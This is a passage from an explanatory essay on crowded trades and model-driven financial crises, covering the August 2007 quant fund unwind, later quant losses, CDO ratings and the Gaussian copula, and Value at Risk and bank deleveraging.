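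Their main argument is that the factors, except price momentum, influenced trading volume about as much on the 8th and 9th as earlier in the week, so heavier selling of factor portfolios can't easily explain the much larger losses. Their estimates of price impact fit the theory less well. Price impact had been high since late July, but it jumped again only on the 10th, when prices were already recovering. The five-minute strategy loses money whether sellers become more aggressive or buyers become scarcer, so its losses alone don't show which happened.

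Investors who did stay earned high returns. A contrarian portfolio bought at the end of 8 August and held for five trading days earned 8.2% without extra leverage.

### A circumstantial case

Khandani and Lo warn in both studies that their evidence is indirect. They did not see any fund's trades or the records of the brokers that lent to the funds, so they can't name the first seller or say whether a lender forced it to sell. Several managers might simply have decided to be more cautious in the same week, without realising how many others held the same shares. In 2007 Khandani and Lo believed that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but a year later they thought that even the firms involved might not have understood what was happening.

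The unwind hypothesis is much more convincing than the alternatives. A sudden failure of the funds' methods would not explain why prices recovered on the fourth day, or why losses were so small on shares of companies that large funds avoided. Khandani and Lo also cite a study by Goldman Sachs's asset management arm that found evidence of similar selling in Japan, Britain and continental Europe. The hypothesis is weakest in its claim that the first sale was forced, which rests mostly on the sale's speed and timing.

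### Measuring crowded trades

The hypothesis is hard to test with public records of what funds own. Greenwood and Thesmar used such records for mutual funds to measure fragility, but the public filings of American investment managers appear only once a quarter and leave out short positions. A market-neutral fund could close its whole portfolio and rebuild it between two filings.

Analysts therefore often infer crowding from prices. The index and risk-model company MSCI publishes a crowding score for each factor. Part of the score is the average correlation between the returns of shares in the top and bottom fifths of the factor's ranking over the previous 63 trading days, after removing the effects of the market and a few other common influences. If many funds buy and sell the same shares together, those shares should move together more than similarities between their businesses would explain.

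The score is harder to interpret when funds are leaving a trade. In August 2007, the five rankings explained an unusually large part of the differences in shares' daily returns, as one would expect when many funds are selling the same portfolios. In a study of a later episode, MSCI interpreted a fall in correlation as a sign that funds were leaving. Both interpretations can be right, because shares may move together while funds are selling them and less so once fewer funds own them. But a measure that can rise during the selling and fall afterwards is not very useful as a warning, especially when it averages over three months and the selling lasts four days.

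### Later losses

Chinese quantitative funds had a similar crisis in February 2024. Many owned shares in small companies, in some cases bought with money borrowed through brokers, and had sold share-index futures to offset general market moves. Small companies' shares plunged while state-backed investors were buying those of large companies, so the futures did not make up for the funds' losses on their shares. As in 2007, funds that cut their positions moved prices further against the others. However, small Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons and were much harder to sell than the American shares of 2007, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the funds caused.

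Quantitative equity funds lost money much more slowly in summer 2025 than in August 2007. Their American portfolios lost 4.2% between the start of June and 25 July, by a Goldman Sachs estimate cited in MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025), while US shares rose by about 8%. Shares that many investors had shorted did very well, and profitable companies, which these funds tend to favour, did badly. Goldman blamed funds trying to get out of crowded trades, especially short positions, according to Reuters' *Quantitative hedge funds on track for worst month in five years* (2025). Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds pare back July losses after challenging summer* (2025) reports that funds recovered about 30% of July's losses in the last week of the month.

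MSCI found that shares that were both heavily shorted and volatile rose more than its model predicted from the two characteristics separately. A fund that had shorted them would have lost more than its risk model predicted. Funds buying back the same short positions could produce this pattern, but so could other investors' enthusiasm for risky shares. MSCI had no data on the funds' holdings and calls its explanation plausible. Its evidence also doesn't include a sudden reversal like the one that made the case for 2007 so strong.

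In October 2025 the losses came faster. Reuters' *Systematic hedge funds hit with daily losses in October, says Goldman Sachs* (2025) describes funds rushing to leave the same trades and having one of their worst four-day returns in almost two years, though they were down only about 1.8% for the month at that point. One large Renaissance Technologies fund reportedly lost about 15% by 10 October, according to Hedgeweek's *Market reversals hit quant hedge funds*, while funds whose managers pick shares themselves were roughly flat.

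In 2026, stock-picking funds lost money alongside quantitative funds. *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August*, by Mackenzie and Cooper of Reuters, reports that between 22 June and early July, quantitative funds' return for the year fell from 14.4% to 10.8%, and stock-picking funds lost 2.2%. Both groups were in crowded trades. In Goldman's data, there was no day between the pandemic and the end of 2025 on which stock-picking, quantitative and multi-strategy funds all lost more than 0.8%. There were three such days in 2026, on 4 February, 28 July and 15 October, according to *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week* (2026).

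Equity market-neutral funds are meant to perform independently of the market. In October 2026, an index of them lost 2.48%, its worst October on record, while the S&P 500 lost 0.87% (Institutional Investor, *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn't Escape the AI Slump in October*). Hedge funds then cut their leverage at the fastest pace since March (Hedgeweek, *Hedge funds slash leverage at fastest pace since March amid October losses*). But the main funds of Citadel and D.E. Shaw, two firms known for quantitative trading, made money that month (Hedgeweek, *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends*, 2026).

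A shared quantitative method can't explain most of the October losses, since people who picked shares by hand owned the same AI-related companies. But the evidence that funds sold together is better than in 2007, because Goldman lends to hedge funds and handles their trades, which lets it see what its clients do. In its data, hedge funds sold more than they bought of a basket of about 100 AI-related shares on each of the five trading days from 8 to 14 October. They mostly sold shares they owned rather than opening new short positions. Whether lenders or loss limits forced them to sell, and how much their sales lowered prices, can still only be inferred, as for August 2007.

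## Credit ratings, the Gaussian copula and the mortgage crisis

The mortgage losses that may have set off the quantitative funds' selling in August 2007 later crippled some of the world's largest banks. Many of the worst losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that banks built from pools of loans or bonds. Three rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, graded these securities by how likely they were to repay, and gave most of them the top grade, AAA. All three agencies used versions of one formula, the Gaussian copula, to estimate how many loans might default together.

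### Turning risky loans into AAA securities

To create a CDO, a bank sets up a separate company that buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for it by selling securities to investors. The securities are divided into tranches, each of which takes losses only after the tranches below it are used up. The lowest is called the equity or junior tranche, the middle ones mezzanine, and the top one senior.

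*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the effect with two bonds. Each should pay $1 but has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing. The bonds are pooled, and the pool is split into two $1 tranches. The junior tranche loses its $1 if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche loses its $1 only if both do. If the defaults are unrelated, the senior tranche has a 1% chance of failing (10% of 10%). If the bonds always default together, it has a 10% chance, so pooling has made it no safer than a single bond.

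Bankers could repeat the process with the riskier tranches. The junior tranche in this example has a 19% chance of failing. If a bank combines it with a junior tranche from an unrelated pool, it can create a new senior tranche that fails only if both do, which has a 3.6% chance of happening. A CDO made from tranches of other pools is called a CDO-squared. Mortgage CDOs were effectively CDO-squareds, because the mortgage-backed securities they bought were often already tranches of pools of home loans. According to Moody's figures cited by Coval and colleagues, CDOs built from such securities grew from 2.6% of the total by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

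### How correlation determines the risk of a tranche

The simplest version of the Gaussian copula, the one-factor model, gives every borrower a score made up of two random numbers. M represents the state of the economy and is the same for everyone. Z represents the borrower's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A loan defaults if

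√ρ·M + √(1−ρ)·Z < Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the loan's probability of default and ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so if p is 5%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −1.645. The square roots make the score a standard normal number, so each loan defaults with probability p whatever the correlation.

In a very large pool, good and bad luck average out across borrowers, but the economy affects them all. For a given M, the share of loans that default is therefore

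Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ·M) ÷ √(1−ρ))

Suppose p is 5%, ρ is 0.2 and the economy is at its 1-in-100 worst, so M is −2.33. The expression inside the outer brackets is then about −0.67, and Φ(−0.67) is about 25%, so about a quarter of the loans default.

The table shows what this means for a senior tranche that covers 80% of the pool and loses money only once losses exceed 20% of the pool, assuming lenders recover nothing from defaulted loans. If 25% of the loans default, the tranche loses 5/80 of its principal, or 6.25%.

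| Correlation ρ | Defaults at the 1-in-100 worst M | Senior tranche's loss in that case | Chance that the senior tranche loses anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 12% | None | 0.01% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 6% | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37.5% | 6.9% |

On average, 5% of the loans default in every row. The expected loss on the entire pool is the same at any correlation, but the senior tranche is about 200 times as likely to lose money at a correlation of 0.2 as at 0.05. Raising the probability of default, p, from 5% to 10% also increases the tranche's chance of a loss, from 2.3% to about 12% at a correlation of 0.2.

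### From Vasicek's formula to Li's copula

The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek worked out the formula for a large pool between 1987 and 1991. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces its history using documents and 114 interviews with people in the industry. Vasicek had almost no data on how companies' fortunes moved together, so he chose the most familiar mathematical form of correlation. In 1997 the bank J.P. Morgan used similar mathematics in CreditMetrics, a program for measuring the risk of a loan portfolio. Both models covered a single period, so they could estimate, for example, whether a company would default within a year, but not when.

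David Li, a statistician who had also trained as an actuary, removed this limit. Actuaries knew that people are more likely to die soon after losing a spouse, and some had begun to use functions called copulas to value pensions for couples. A copula joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. Li (2000), in *On Default Correlation*, treated a company's default like a person's death. For companies A and B, the probability that both default by time t is

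Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(F_A(t)), Φ⁻¹(F_B(t)), ρ)

F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the probabilities that each company defaults by time t, and Φ₂ is the joint normal distribution of two variables with correlation ρ. Li showed that CreditMetrics had already been using a single-period version of this copula without calling it a copula.

One of his examples is a contract that pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years. With the default rates and interest rate he assumed, the contract is worth 58 cents if the defaults are unrelated, but only 16 cents if the companies always default together.

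Li recommended estimating each company's default probability from the current price of its debt. He argued that past default rates could be out of date and that rating agencies reacted more slowly than markets. Banks' derivatives traders followed this approach, and they also ran the model backwards to find the correlation implied by a tranche's market price. Some began calling themselves correlation traders.

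The rating agencies used simpler versions and relied on historical default records. S&P introduced a single-period model in 2001 and adopted a full copula like Li's only in December 2005. Fitch kept its single-period model and ran it once for each year of a CDO's life.

### The correlation losses of May 2005

The traders had their own crisis two years before the mortgage crisis. Investment banks had sold their clients many securities that imitated mezzanine tranches of pools of company debt. In effect, the clients were insuring the banks against defaults. The banks had more of this insurance than they wanted, so they passed some of it on to hedge funds.

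The hedge funds sold insurance on equity tranches and bought insurance on mezzanine tranches, collecting more in premiums than they paid. They chose the amounts so that if companies' creditworthiness changed generally, gains on one position would roughly offset losses on the other. But they could lose money if just one or two companies got into trouble, because a single default can hurt an equity tranche, while it takes several to reach a mezzanine one.

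On 5 May 2005 S&P cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to below investment grade, the range from BBB− upwards that many investors require. A large hedge fund then apparently decided to close its trade, which meant buying insurance on equity tranches and selling it on mezzanine tranches. This made equity-tranche insurance more expensive and mezzanine-tranche insurance cheaper, and both changes hurt every fund with the same trade. When other funds also tried to close their trades, they moved prices further. On some days no correlation value could make the standard model match market prices.

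Several hedge funds and some banks lost heavily, but no large firm failed. This account comes mostly from interviews in *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014). MacKenzie and Spears could not confirm which fund sold first. A banker told the *Financial Times* at the time that people had thought the models almost infallible. One of MacKenzie's interviewees disagreed, saying that everyone knew the trade was hedged only if nothing else changed. Whether or not people trusted the models, this was a crowded trade like those of Long-Term Capital Management's imitators in 1998.

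### How a few agencies' models became everyone's

Traders could at least compare their models with market prices, but investors in mortgage CDOs mostly relied on ratings. Many investment managers could buy few or no securities below investment grade. Under international rules, banks needed only half as much capital for AAA securities as for other investment-grade securities. Before 2008, a AAA rating therefore made a security available to a huge group of buyers. Regulators have since removed ratings from some of their rules.

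The agencies graded CDOs on the same scale as company bonds. According to Fitch, about 60% of structured products (securities made by pooling and tranching) were rated AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate issues. The structured products often paid more interest than company bonds with the same rating, so an investor could earn more while still following the rules. Many investors did no analysis of their own, and even some specialists relied on the agencies. A senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs gave MacKenzie a blank stare when he asked which correlation model the firm used.

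The banks that designed CDOs could download the agencies' software and see what rating a proposed deal would get. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still produce large AAA tranches. Such a search would favour loans that the market priced as riskier than the agency's model implied. Because investors all relied on the same ratings, a bank that found loans whose risk the model underestimated could sell the resulting CDO to almost any of them. If thousands of investors had used different models, a loan whose risk one model underestimated would have appealed to only a few buyers.

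*The alchemy of CDO credit ratings* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) shows how standardised the products became. It examines 3,912 tranches of collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs made from company loans. About 71% of the securities by value were rated AAA, although most of the pools had an average rating of B, well below investment grade. Some 63% of the deals used one of four structures. Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that the designers worked from a standard template that achieved the highest rating at the lowest cost. However, CLOs had held up much better than mortgage CDOs by the time the paper was published, so uniform structures and a large gap between pool and tranche ratings do not prove that the ratings were wrong.

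Many CDOs had ratings from two agencies, but the second rating was a weaker safeguard against one agency's mistakes than it should have been. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* reports that S&P and Moody's often disagreed considerably about correlations, and sometimes about the quality of the pool, yet typically approved AAA tranches of exactly the same size. Each agency tended to adjust its result upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Investors paid extra for tranches with two AAA ratings, but these defaulted more often than tranches with only one.

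### What small errors did to ratings

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds each. Every bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half of a defaulted bond's value. The correlation between defaults was 0.2 within each pool and zero between pools. In each pool the junior tranche took the first 6% of losses, the mezzanine tranche the next 6% and the senior tranche the rest. Coval and colleagues then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared with the same three layers. The table shows how the ratings, without their plus and minus signs, change if these assumptions are wrong.

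| Tranche | Original assumptions | Correlation of 0.4 | Default probability of 7.5% | Default probability of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDO, mezzanine | BBB | BB | B | CCC |
| CDO, senior | AAA | A | AAA | A |
| CDO-squared, mezzanine | AAA | B | BBB | Below the scale |
| CDO-squared, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

If the default probability is 10% instead of 5%, the ordinary senior tranche loses its AAA rating but only 0.01% of its expected payment. The mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared, also initially rated AAA, loses half of its expected payment. Its payments depend on whether losses in the original pools reach a narrow band between 6% and 12%, so if the bonds are modestly riskier than estimated, many of the tranches the CDO-squared owns can be wiped out at once.

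The simulation may even understate the risk of mortgage CDOs, because it assumes that defaults in different pools are unrelated. That is hard to believe of home loans made in the same country within the same few years.

Ratings also didn't distinguish securities likely to fail in a recession from those that might fail at any time. A company can go bankrupt in a good year because of its own mistakes. A large pool of debts averages out such individual failures, so a senior tranche usually fails only when the whole economy is doing badly and its owner is probably losing money elsewhere too. Investors should demand more interest for that risk, but Coval and colleagues found that senior tranches paid far too little extra.

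The actual errors were much larger than those in the table. In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs made from mortgage and other asset-backed securities, including 14% of those it had first rated AAA. Of 30 AAA tranches from such CDOs that the investment bank Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 had fallen below investment grade by the following summer. By August 2008 an index of 20 subprime mortgage securities originally rated BBB traded at about 5 cents on the dollar. A CDO made from securities like these had almost no chance of repaying its investors.

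### Did the formula cause the crisis?

Li became famous when Salmon (2009), in the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, blamed his formula for helping to bring down the world's financial system. Salmon wrote that people were making so much money with the formula that they largely ignored warnings about its limits.

Many users of the Gaussian copula were well aware of its limits. Before the crisis, MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight quants, the specialists who build financial models. Five gave an opinion of the copula, and four of those were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. One common complaint was that a single correlation should have explained the prices of all the tranches of a pool, but traders always had to assume a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the mezzanine ones.

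Banks kept using the Gaussian copula mainly because everyone else did, which shows that firms can share a method without believing it is right. Traders wanted the expected profit on a deal lasting five or ten years to count towards their bonus in the first year. Accountants and auditors were more willing to accept this if the trader had valued the deal with the standard model, and risk managers used the same model to check whether the trader had hedged it properly. A trader with a better model could have shown losses for years while the rest of the market went on using the old one. J.P. Morgan promoted a version developed by its own quants to other firms, and adopted it itself only about a year later, because by then everyone else was using it.

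The desks that used the most advanced versions of the model also did not cause the fatal losses. They could lose a billion dollars, which a global bank can survive. Citigroup lost $34 billion on mortgage CDOs, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and the Swiss bank UBS $22 billion. Derivatives departments often had no role in these products. Other groups built them and did little analysis beyond checking what rating they would get.

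The case against the formula is stronger for the rating agencies, but their problems began with its inputs. Subprime lending grew from about $97 billion in 1996 to $600 billion in 2006, so most of the default records came from years of rising house prices. Meanwhile, lenders were accepting more borrowers with little or no proof of income. In March 2007, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch what would happen to its model if house prices fell by 1–2% a year for an extended period. Fitch replied that the model would break down completely.

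The agencies also lacked good data on correlation. S&P assumed a correlation of 0.3 between two securities backed by the same type of loan, such as subprime mortgages, the same figure it used for two companies in the same industry. The agencies had one group rate the mortgage securities and another use those ratings to assess the CDO, so any mistake by the first group passed into the second group's model.

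Even the Gaussian copula would have revealed the danger with better inputs. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.2, raising the default probability from 5% to 20% raises the senior tranche's chance of a loss from 2.3% to 42%. The formula does tend to underestimate extreme events, as even its one defender among the five quants acknowledged. A different formula might have required thicker protection for senior tranches, but it would still have needed a realistic default rate.

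Goldman Sachs's case is a partial test of this. The bank estimated default probabilities and correlations for mortgage CDOs from market prices instead of historical records, and it started betting against subprime mortgages in late 2006. MacKenzie and Spears think this approach may have contributed to that decision, but lawsuits against the bank prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

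The agencies did not always follow their models, either. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) studied 916 CDOs rated by one of the major agencies and found that the agency frequently approved a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. The paper's 2009 draft puts the average increase at 12.1% of the CDO and reports that 84% of the adjustments were upwards. In the fifth of deals where the model allowed the smallest AAA tranches, the AAA share averaged 42.6% of the CDO under the model and 69.4% as approved by the agency.

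Griffin and Tang could not explain the adjustments by the manager's experience or by extra protection such as insurance, either of which could have justified overruling the model. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's default standard for AA, one grade lower. After allowing for both the adjustments and the looser default standard, the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. Many of these securities would therefore have had lower ratings if the agency had more strictly applied the formula blamed for the crisis.

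The agencies had a financial reason to be generous, because the banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings. In 2006 Moody's earned 44% of its revenue from structured products and 32% from corporate bonds. A CDO's designer who disliked a rating could change the size of the tranches or go to another agency. A committee of central bankers had concluded in 2005 that the conflict of interest was no worse than for ordinary bonds, because an agency that gave bad ratings would damage its reputation. But emails that the SEC later collected suggest that some analysts had doubts about the ratings. One said that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", and complained that her agency's model missed half of one deal's risk.

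The formula mattered because it turned a rough guess about correlation into a precise size for the AAA tranche, which gave banks a fixed target when designing securities. The formula did not require anyone to assume that house prices would keep rising or to approve tranches larger than it supported. Li's contribution, modelling the timing of defaults, hardly mattered because the agencies had only partly adopted it by the crisis.

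### A shared error without a shared selling rule

Investors in mortgage CDOs shared a mistaken belief about how likely the securities were to repay, whereas the portfolio insurers of 1987 shared a rule for when to sell. The CDO investors' error could do damage even if they didn't all trade at once, and it built up over several years in which hardly anyone was forced to sell.

A market-neutral fund that kept its positions through the second week of August 2007 recovered most of its losses by Friday. Holding on did not help an investor who owned a failed CDO tranche, even without debt, because the homeowners had stopped paying. A trading halt or an emergency loan can give buyers time to return after a fire sale, but neither can reverse losses from mortgage defaults.

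MacKenzie and Spears argue that the market's reliance on models that assumed low default rates and modest correlations helped to produce defaults that were both numerous and highly correlated. CDOs bought so many of the riskier mortgage securities that they displaced the traditional buyers, who had examined the underlying loans with great care. Demand for CDOs also made borrowing cheaper, which pushed up house prices and drew in more borrowers who could repay only if prices kept rising.

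Once the error came to light, forced selling made the losses worse. A fund restricted to investment-grade securities may have to sell any that an agency downgrades below that level, so ratings could also lead many funds to sell the same securities at once. Many banks had bought AAA tranches largely with borrowed money, and their losses forced them to sell other assets.

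## Value at Risk and bank deleveraging, 1994 to 2009

When mortgage losses hit the large banks in 2007 and 2008, most of them measured their trading risk with Value at Risk (VaR). A bank's daily trading losses should exceed its 99% VaR on only 1 day in 100. Economists had warned since 2000 that if banks used VaR to limit their positions, a rise in volatility could make them all sell at once, even if none of them had changed its estimate of what its assets were worth.

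### How banks compute VaR

The most common method is historical simulation. A bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days. Its 99% VaR is roughly the fifth-largest loss. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large US banks, three of which used the standard version of this method. The five banks used between one and five years of price history, which they updated with an average lag of about a month.

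Another method is to estimate volatility and assume that returns follow a bell curve. Such a return falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its average 1 time in 100. If the average is close to zero and σ is the standard deviation,

VaR = 2.33 × σ × value of the position

RiskMetrics, a method that the bank J.P. Morgan published in 1994, updates σ every day:

today's σ² = 0.94 × yesterday's σ² + 0.06 × (yesterday's return)²

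Suppose volatility has been 1% a day, so a position of 100 has a VaR of 2.33. If the price then falls 5% in a day, this formula raises estimated volatility to 1.56% and the VaR of a position of 100 to 3.64. A simple average over the last 250 days would raise the VaR only to 2.44. A 5% price rise would have the same effect, because the formula squares the return.

Jorion, in *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002), dates the first mention of VaR to 1993, though the idea is older. J.P. Morgan gave RiskMetrics away, along with the volatility and correlation estimates needed to use it, which helped VaR to spread. Regulators then built VaR into their rules. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, agreed to let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. From the end of 1997 the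 requirement was

capital = the larger of yesterday's VaR and k × average VaR over the last 60 trading days

with k at least 3 and VaR covering a ten-day period. Banks had to use at least a year of data, and the data had to be at least six months old on average. This ruled out the RiskMetrics formula above, in which the average age is about 17 days. Banks also had to use the same model in their own management, so the regulators' choices affected internal decisions as well.

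### From a measure to a trading rule

Suppose a bank keeps just enough equity to cover its 99% VaR, so that it has a 1% chance of losing all of it over the period that σ describes. With equity of E, the most it can own is

assets = E ÷ (2.33 × σ)

| Situation | Volatility σ | Equity | Largest permitted assets | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm market | 4% | 10 | 107 | 10.7 |
| Volatility doubles | 8% | 10 | 54 | 5.4 |
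| Volatility doubles and assets lose 2% | 8% | 7.9 | 42 | 5.4 |

Suppose a bank has assets of 107 and equity of 10, and keeps its Value at Risk in proportion to its equity. When volatility doubles, it has to sell half of its assets, even if it has lost nothing and its opinion of them hasn't changed. If the assets have also lost 2% of their value, it has to sell 63. A bank that kept its leverage at 10.7 instead would sell only about 21 after the same loss.

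If many banks sell and prices become more volatile, σ rises again and banks have to sell more. In quiet years the rule encourages growth, because a fall in σ from 8% to 4% lets the bank double its assets without new equity. The rule is therefore procyclical: it makes upswings larger and downswings deeper. Banks are largest after a long calm, so a shock at that point would force them to sell the most.

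### The warnings of 2000 and 2001

Persaud (2000), in *Sending the Herd off the Cliff Edge*, argued that risk limits sensitive to market prices could spread a crisis. Institutional Investor's *Mass in motion* describes how this might start. A small rise in volatility sets off internal alarms at a few institutions with large holdings, and they sell. Their sales make the market more volatile, which brings other banks to their limits. Persaud thought such risk management would probably do good in the long run, but that in the meantime investors often herded and struggled to tell good investments from unsustainable ones.

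The following year, in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, seven academics objected to planned changes in the Basel rules (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001). They argued that a volatility forecast, unlike a weather forecast, affects what it predicts, because banks trade in response to it. Different firms' trades more or less cancel out in calm markets, but in a crisis firms with similar models are likely to make similar trades, so data from calm years are then of little use. Daníelsson (2001) reached the same conclusion in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, after a survey of risk models.

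Daníelsson and colleagues give the fall of the dollar against the yen in October 1998 as an example. Banks, hedge funds and companies had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets, and many people expected the dollar to rise from about 130 yen to 150 or more. Instead it fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days as holders of the trade sold at the same time. This is a good example of a crowded trade but a weaker example of VaR causing sales, since the sales they list came from stop-loss orders and the closing of option hedges.

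When cautious banks sell in a falling market, bolder investors normally buy. Daníelsson and colleagues' more original argument is that a VaR limit may prevent them from doing so. In simulations they cite, VaR regulation lowered prices, made assets harder to sell, and made the effects of a shock larger and longer. But *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* describes conditions under which a VaR rule steadies lending by making leverage move against the business cycle.

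### Jorion's reply, and the evidence from 1998

Persaud's critics had a natural test case in 1998, the first year of the VaR-based capital rules and the year of Russia's default and the near-failure of Long-Term Capital Management. Jorion argued that the rules could not have caused the panic because the capital requirement is based on a 60-day average of VaR and so moves too slowly. Suppose a bank's VaR has been steady at 10, requiring capital of 30, and then doubles to 20 and stays there. The requirement rises to 30.5 after one day at the new level and 40 after 20 trading days, and takes 60 days to reach 60. Jorion calculated that the requirement for a fixed holding of US shares, using historical simulation, peaked only at the end of November 1998, after the crisis had ended. Investment banks and hedge funds did not have to follow the rules, and commercial banks had much more capital than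 the rules demanded.

The selling loop also requires banks to hold similar positions. Jorion tested this condition on US banks in *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk*. Earlier, for *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001) obtained the daily trading profits and VaRs of six large US banks, mostly from January 1998 to March 2000. The correlation between two banks' daily profits averaged only about 0.17. The correlations between their VaRs were negative as often as positive, even during the turmoil from August to October 1998.

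The banks' VaRs changed little in response to that turmoil, ranging from 20% lower to 30% higher than in the previous three months. Berkowitz and O'Brien also calculated a VaR for each bank from recent swings in its own profits, and this measure rose by between 80% and 250% for four of the banks.

These findings are strong evidence against a selling loop driven by regulatory capital, but weaker evidence against one driven by the limits banks set for their own traders. A trader's daily limit need not involve a 60-day average, and MacKenzie's interviewees recalled that some banks' VaR limits forced traders to cut positions in 1998.

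Low correlations between banks' total profits don't rule out crowded trades. LTCM's imitators may each have copied a different part of its portfolio, and so had little in common. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the profit correlations roughly doubled when they measured profits over five days instead of one. In their data, a bank's daily loss exceeded its VaR 16 times, and 14 of those breaches fell in the same three months, August to October 1998, though not necessarily on the same days.

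Jorion concluded that regulators should care more about a stable capital requirement than about an accurate VaR. However, a VaR that adjusts slowly is too low just as a crisis begins.

### How leverage followed VaR from 2001 to 2009

Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, tested the VaR rule on eight US institutions. These were the five big investment banks (Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Bear Stearns) and three commercial banks with large trading operations (JPMorgan Chase, Citibank and Bank of America). They calculated each bank's unit VaR, which is its VaR per dollar of assets. If a bank keeps its VaR equal to its equity, then

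leverage = 1 ÷ unit VaR

Average unit VaR stayed within a narrow range from 2001 to early 2007, then rose during the crisis by more than five times its standard deviation in the earlier period. Average leverage rose slowly until the crisis at Bear Stearns in March 2008, then fell between the second and fourth quarters of that year by more than five times its pre-crisis standard deviation. The ratio of VaR to equity barely changed, as one would expect if the banks were cutting their assets to keep VaR in line with their equity.

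Dealers' equity changed little in good times or bad. Adrian and Shin found that, among all US securities dealers between 1990 and 2012, a $1 change in assets typically came with a change of almost exactly $1 in debt. Dealers borrowed to grow and repaid debt to shrink, so their leverage was highest in booms.

The results for individual firms are less striking. In 185 observations of the five investment banks, leverage fell when unit VaR rose, but by less than the rule predicts. Under the rule, leverage should halve if unit VaR doubles, but Adrian and Shin's estimates imply a fall of 23–28%. Between mid-2007 and the end of 2009, changes in the average leverage of all eight banks were closer to the prediction.

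This pattern may be partly arithmetic, because unit VaR and leverage are both calculated from total assets. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, equity of 5 and a VaR of 1. It sells 20 of very safe bonds, which contribute almost nothing to VaR, and repays debt. Its unit VaR rises from 1% to 1.25%, its leverage falls from 20 to 16, and its VaR is still a fifth of its equity. A bank following the VaR rule would show the same proportions, but this bank might have sold the bonds because it needed cash.

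The steady ratio of VaR to equity also relies on figures the banks produced themselves. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016), in *Strategic under reporting of bank risk*, found that banks significantly under-report their trading risk when their equity is low, particularly when the financial system is under stress. A weakened bank could therefore keep its reported VaR in line with its equity partly by under-reporting risk rather than selling assets.

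### Losses larger than VaR in 2007 and 2008

Banks' filings show how poorly VaR kept up with the market. *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015), by the risk-measurement firm Northstar, compares the breaches that seven firms reported with the number they should have had. A firm should have about 13 breaches a year if it reports a 95% VaR, and two or three if it reports a 99% VaR.

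| Firm | VaR level | Years of data | Expected breaches | Actual breaches, 2007–08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2 | 5 | 34 |
| Bank of America | 99% | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 1 | 13 | 27 |
| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 2 | 25 | 33 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 2 | 25 | 23 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 1 | 13 | 4 |

The Swiss bank UBS did worse than any of them. It breached its 99% VaR 16 times in the third quarter of 2007, its first breaches since 1998, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*. UBS reported 29 breaches for all of 2007 and 50 for 2008.

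In the calm years from 2002 to 2006, the seven firms in the table reported just 12 breaches between them, when Northstar would have expected 141. Their VaRs were too high in those years and then mostly too low during the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszeń found the same change in the confidential daily records of their five US banks. From June 2007, these banks lost more than their 99% VaR on between 2.7% and 10% of days. Their earlier VaRs looked too high partly because the banks' daily profits included fees and their VaRs did not. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), the published version of the study, reports that the banks' VaRs were too high again after the crisis.

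So many breaches suggest that VaR limits were looser than intended when the crisis began and are therefore unlikely to have caused the first sales. Banks' VaRs later rose together. O'Brien and Szerszen found correlations of 0.58 to 0.82 between them during the crisis, compared with −0.11 to 0.71 before it. But the VaRs took months to catch up, and O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that such a slow adjustment could have set off a strong selling loop.

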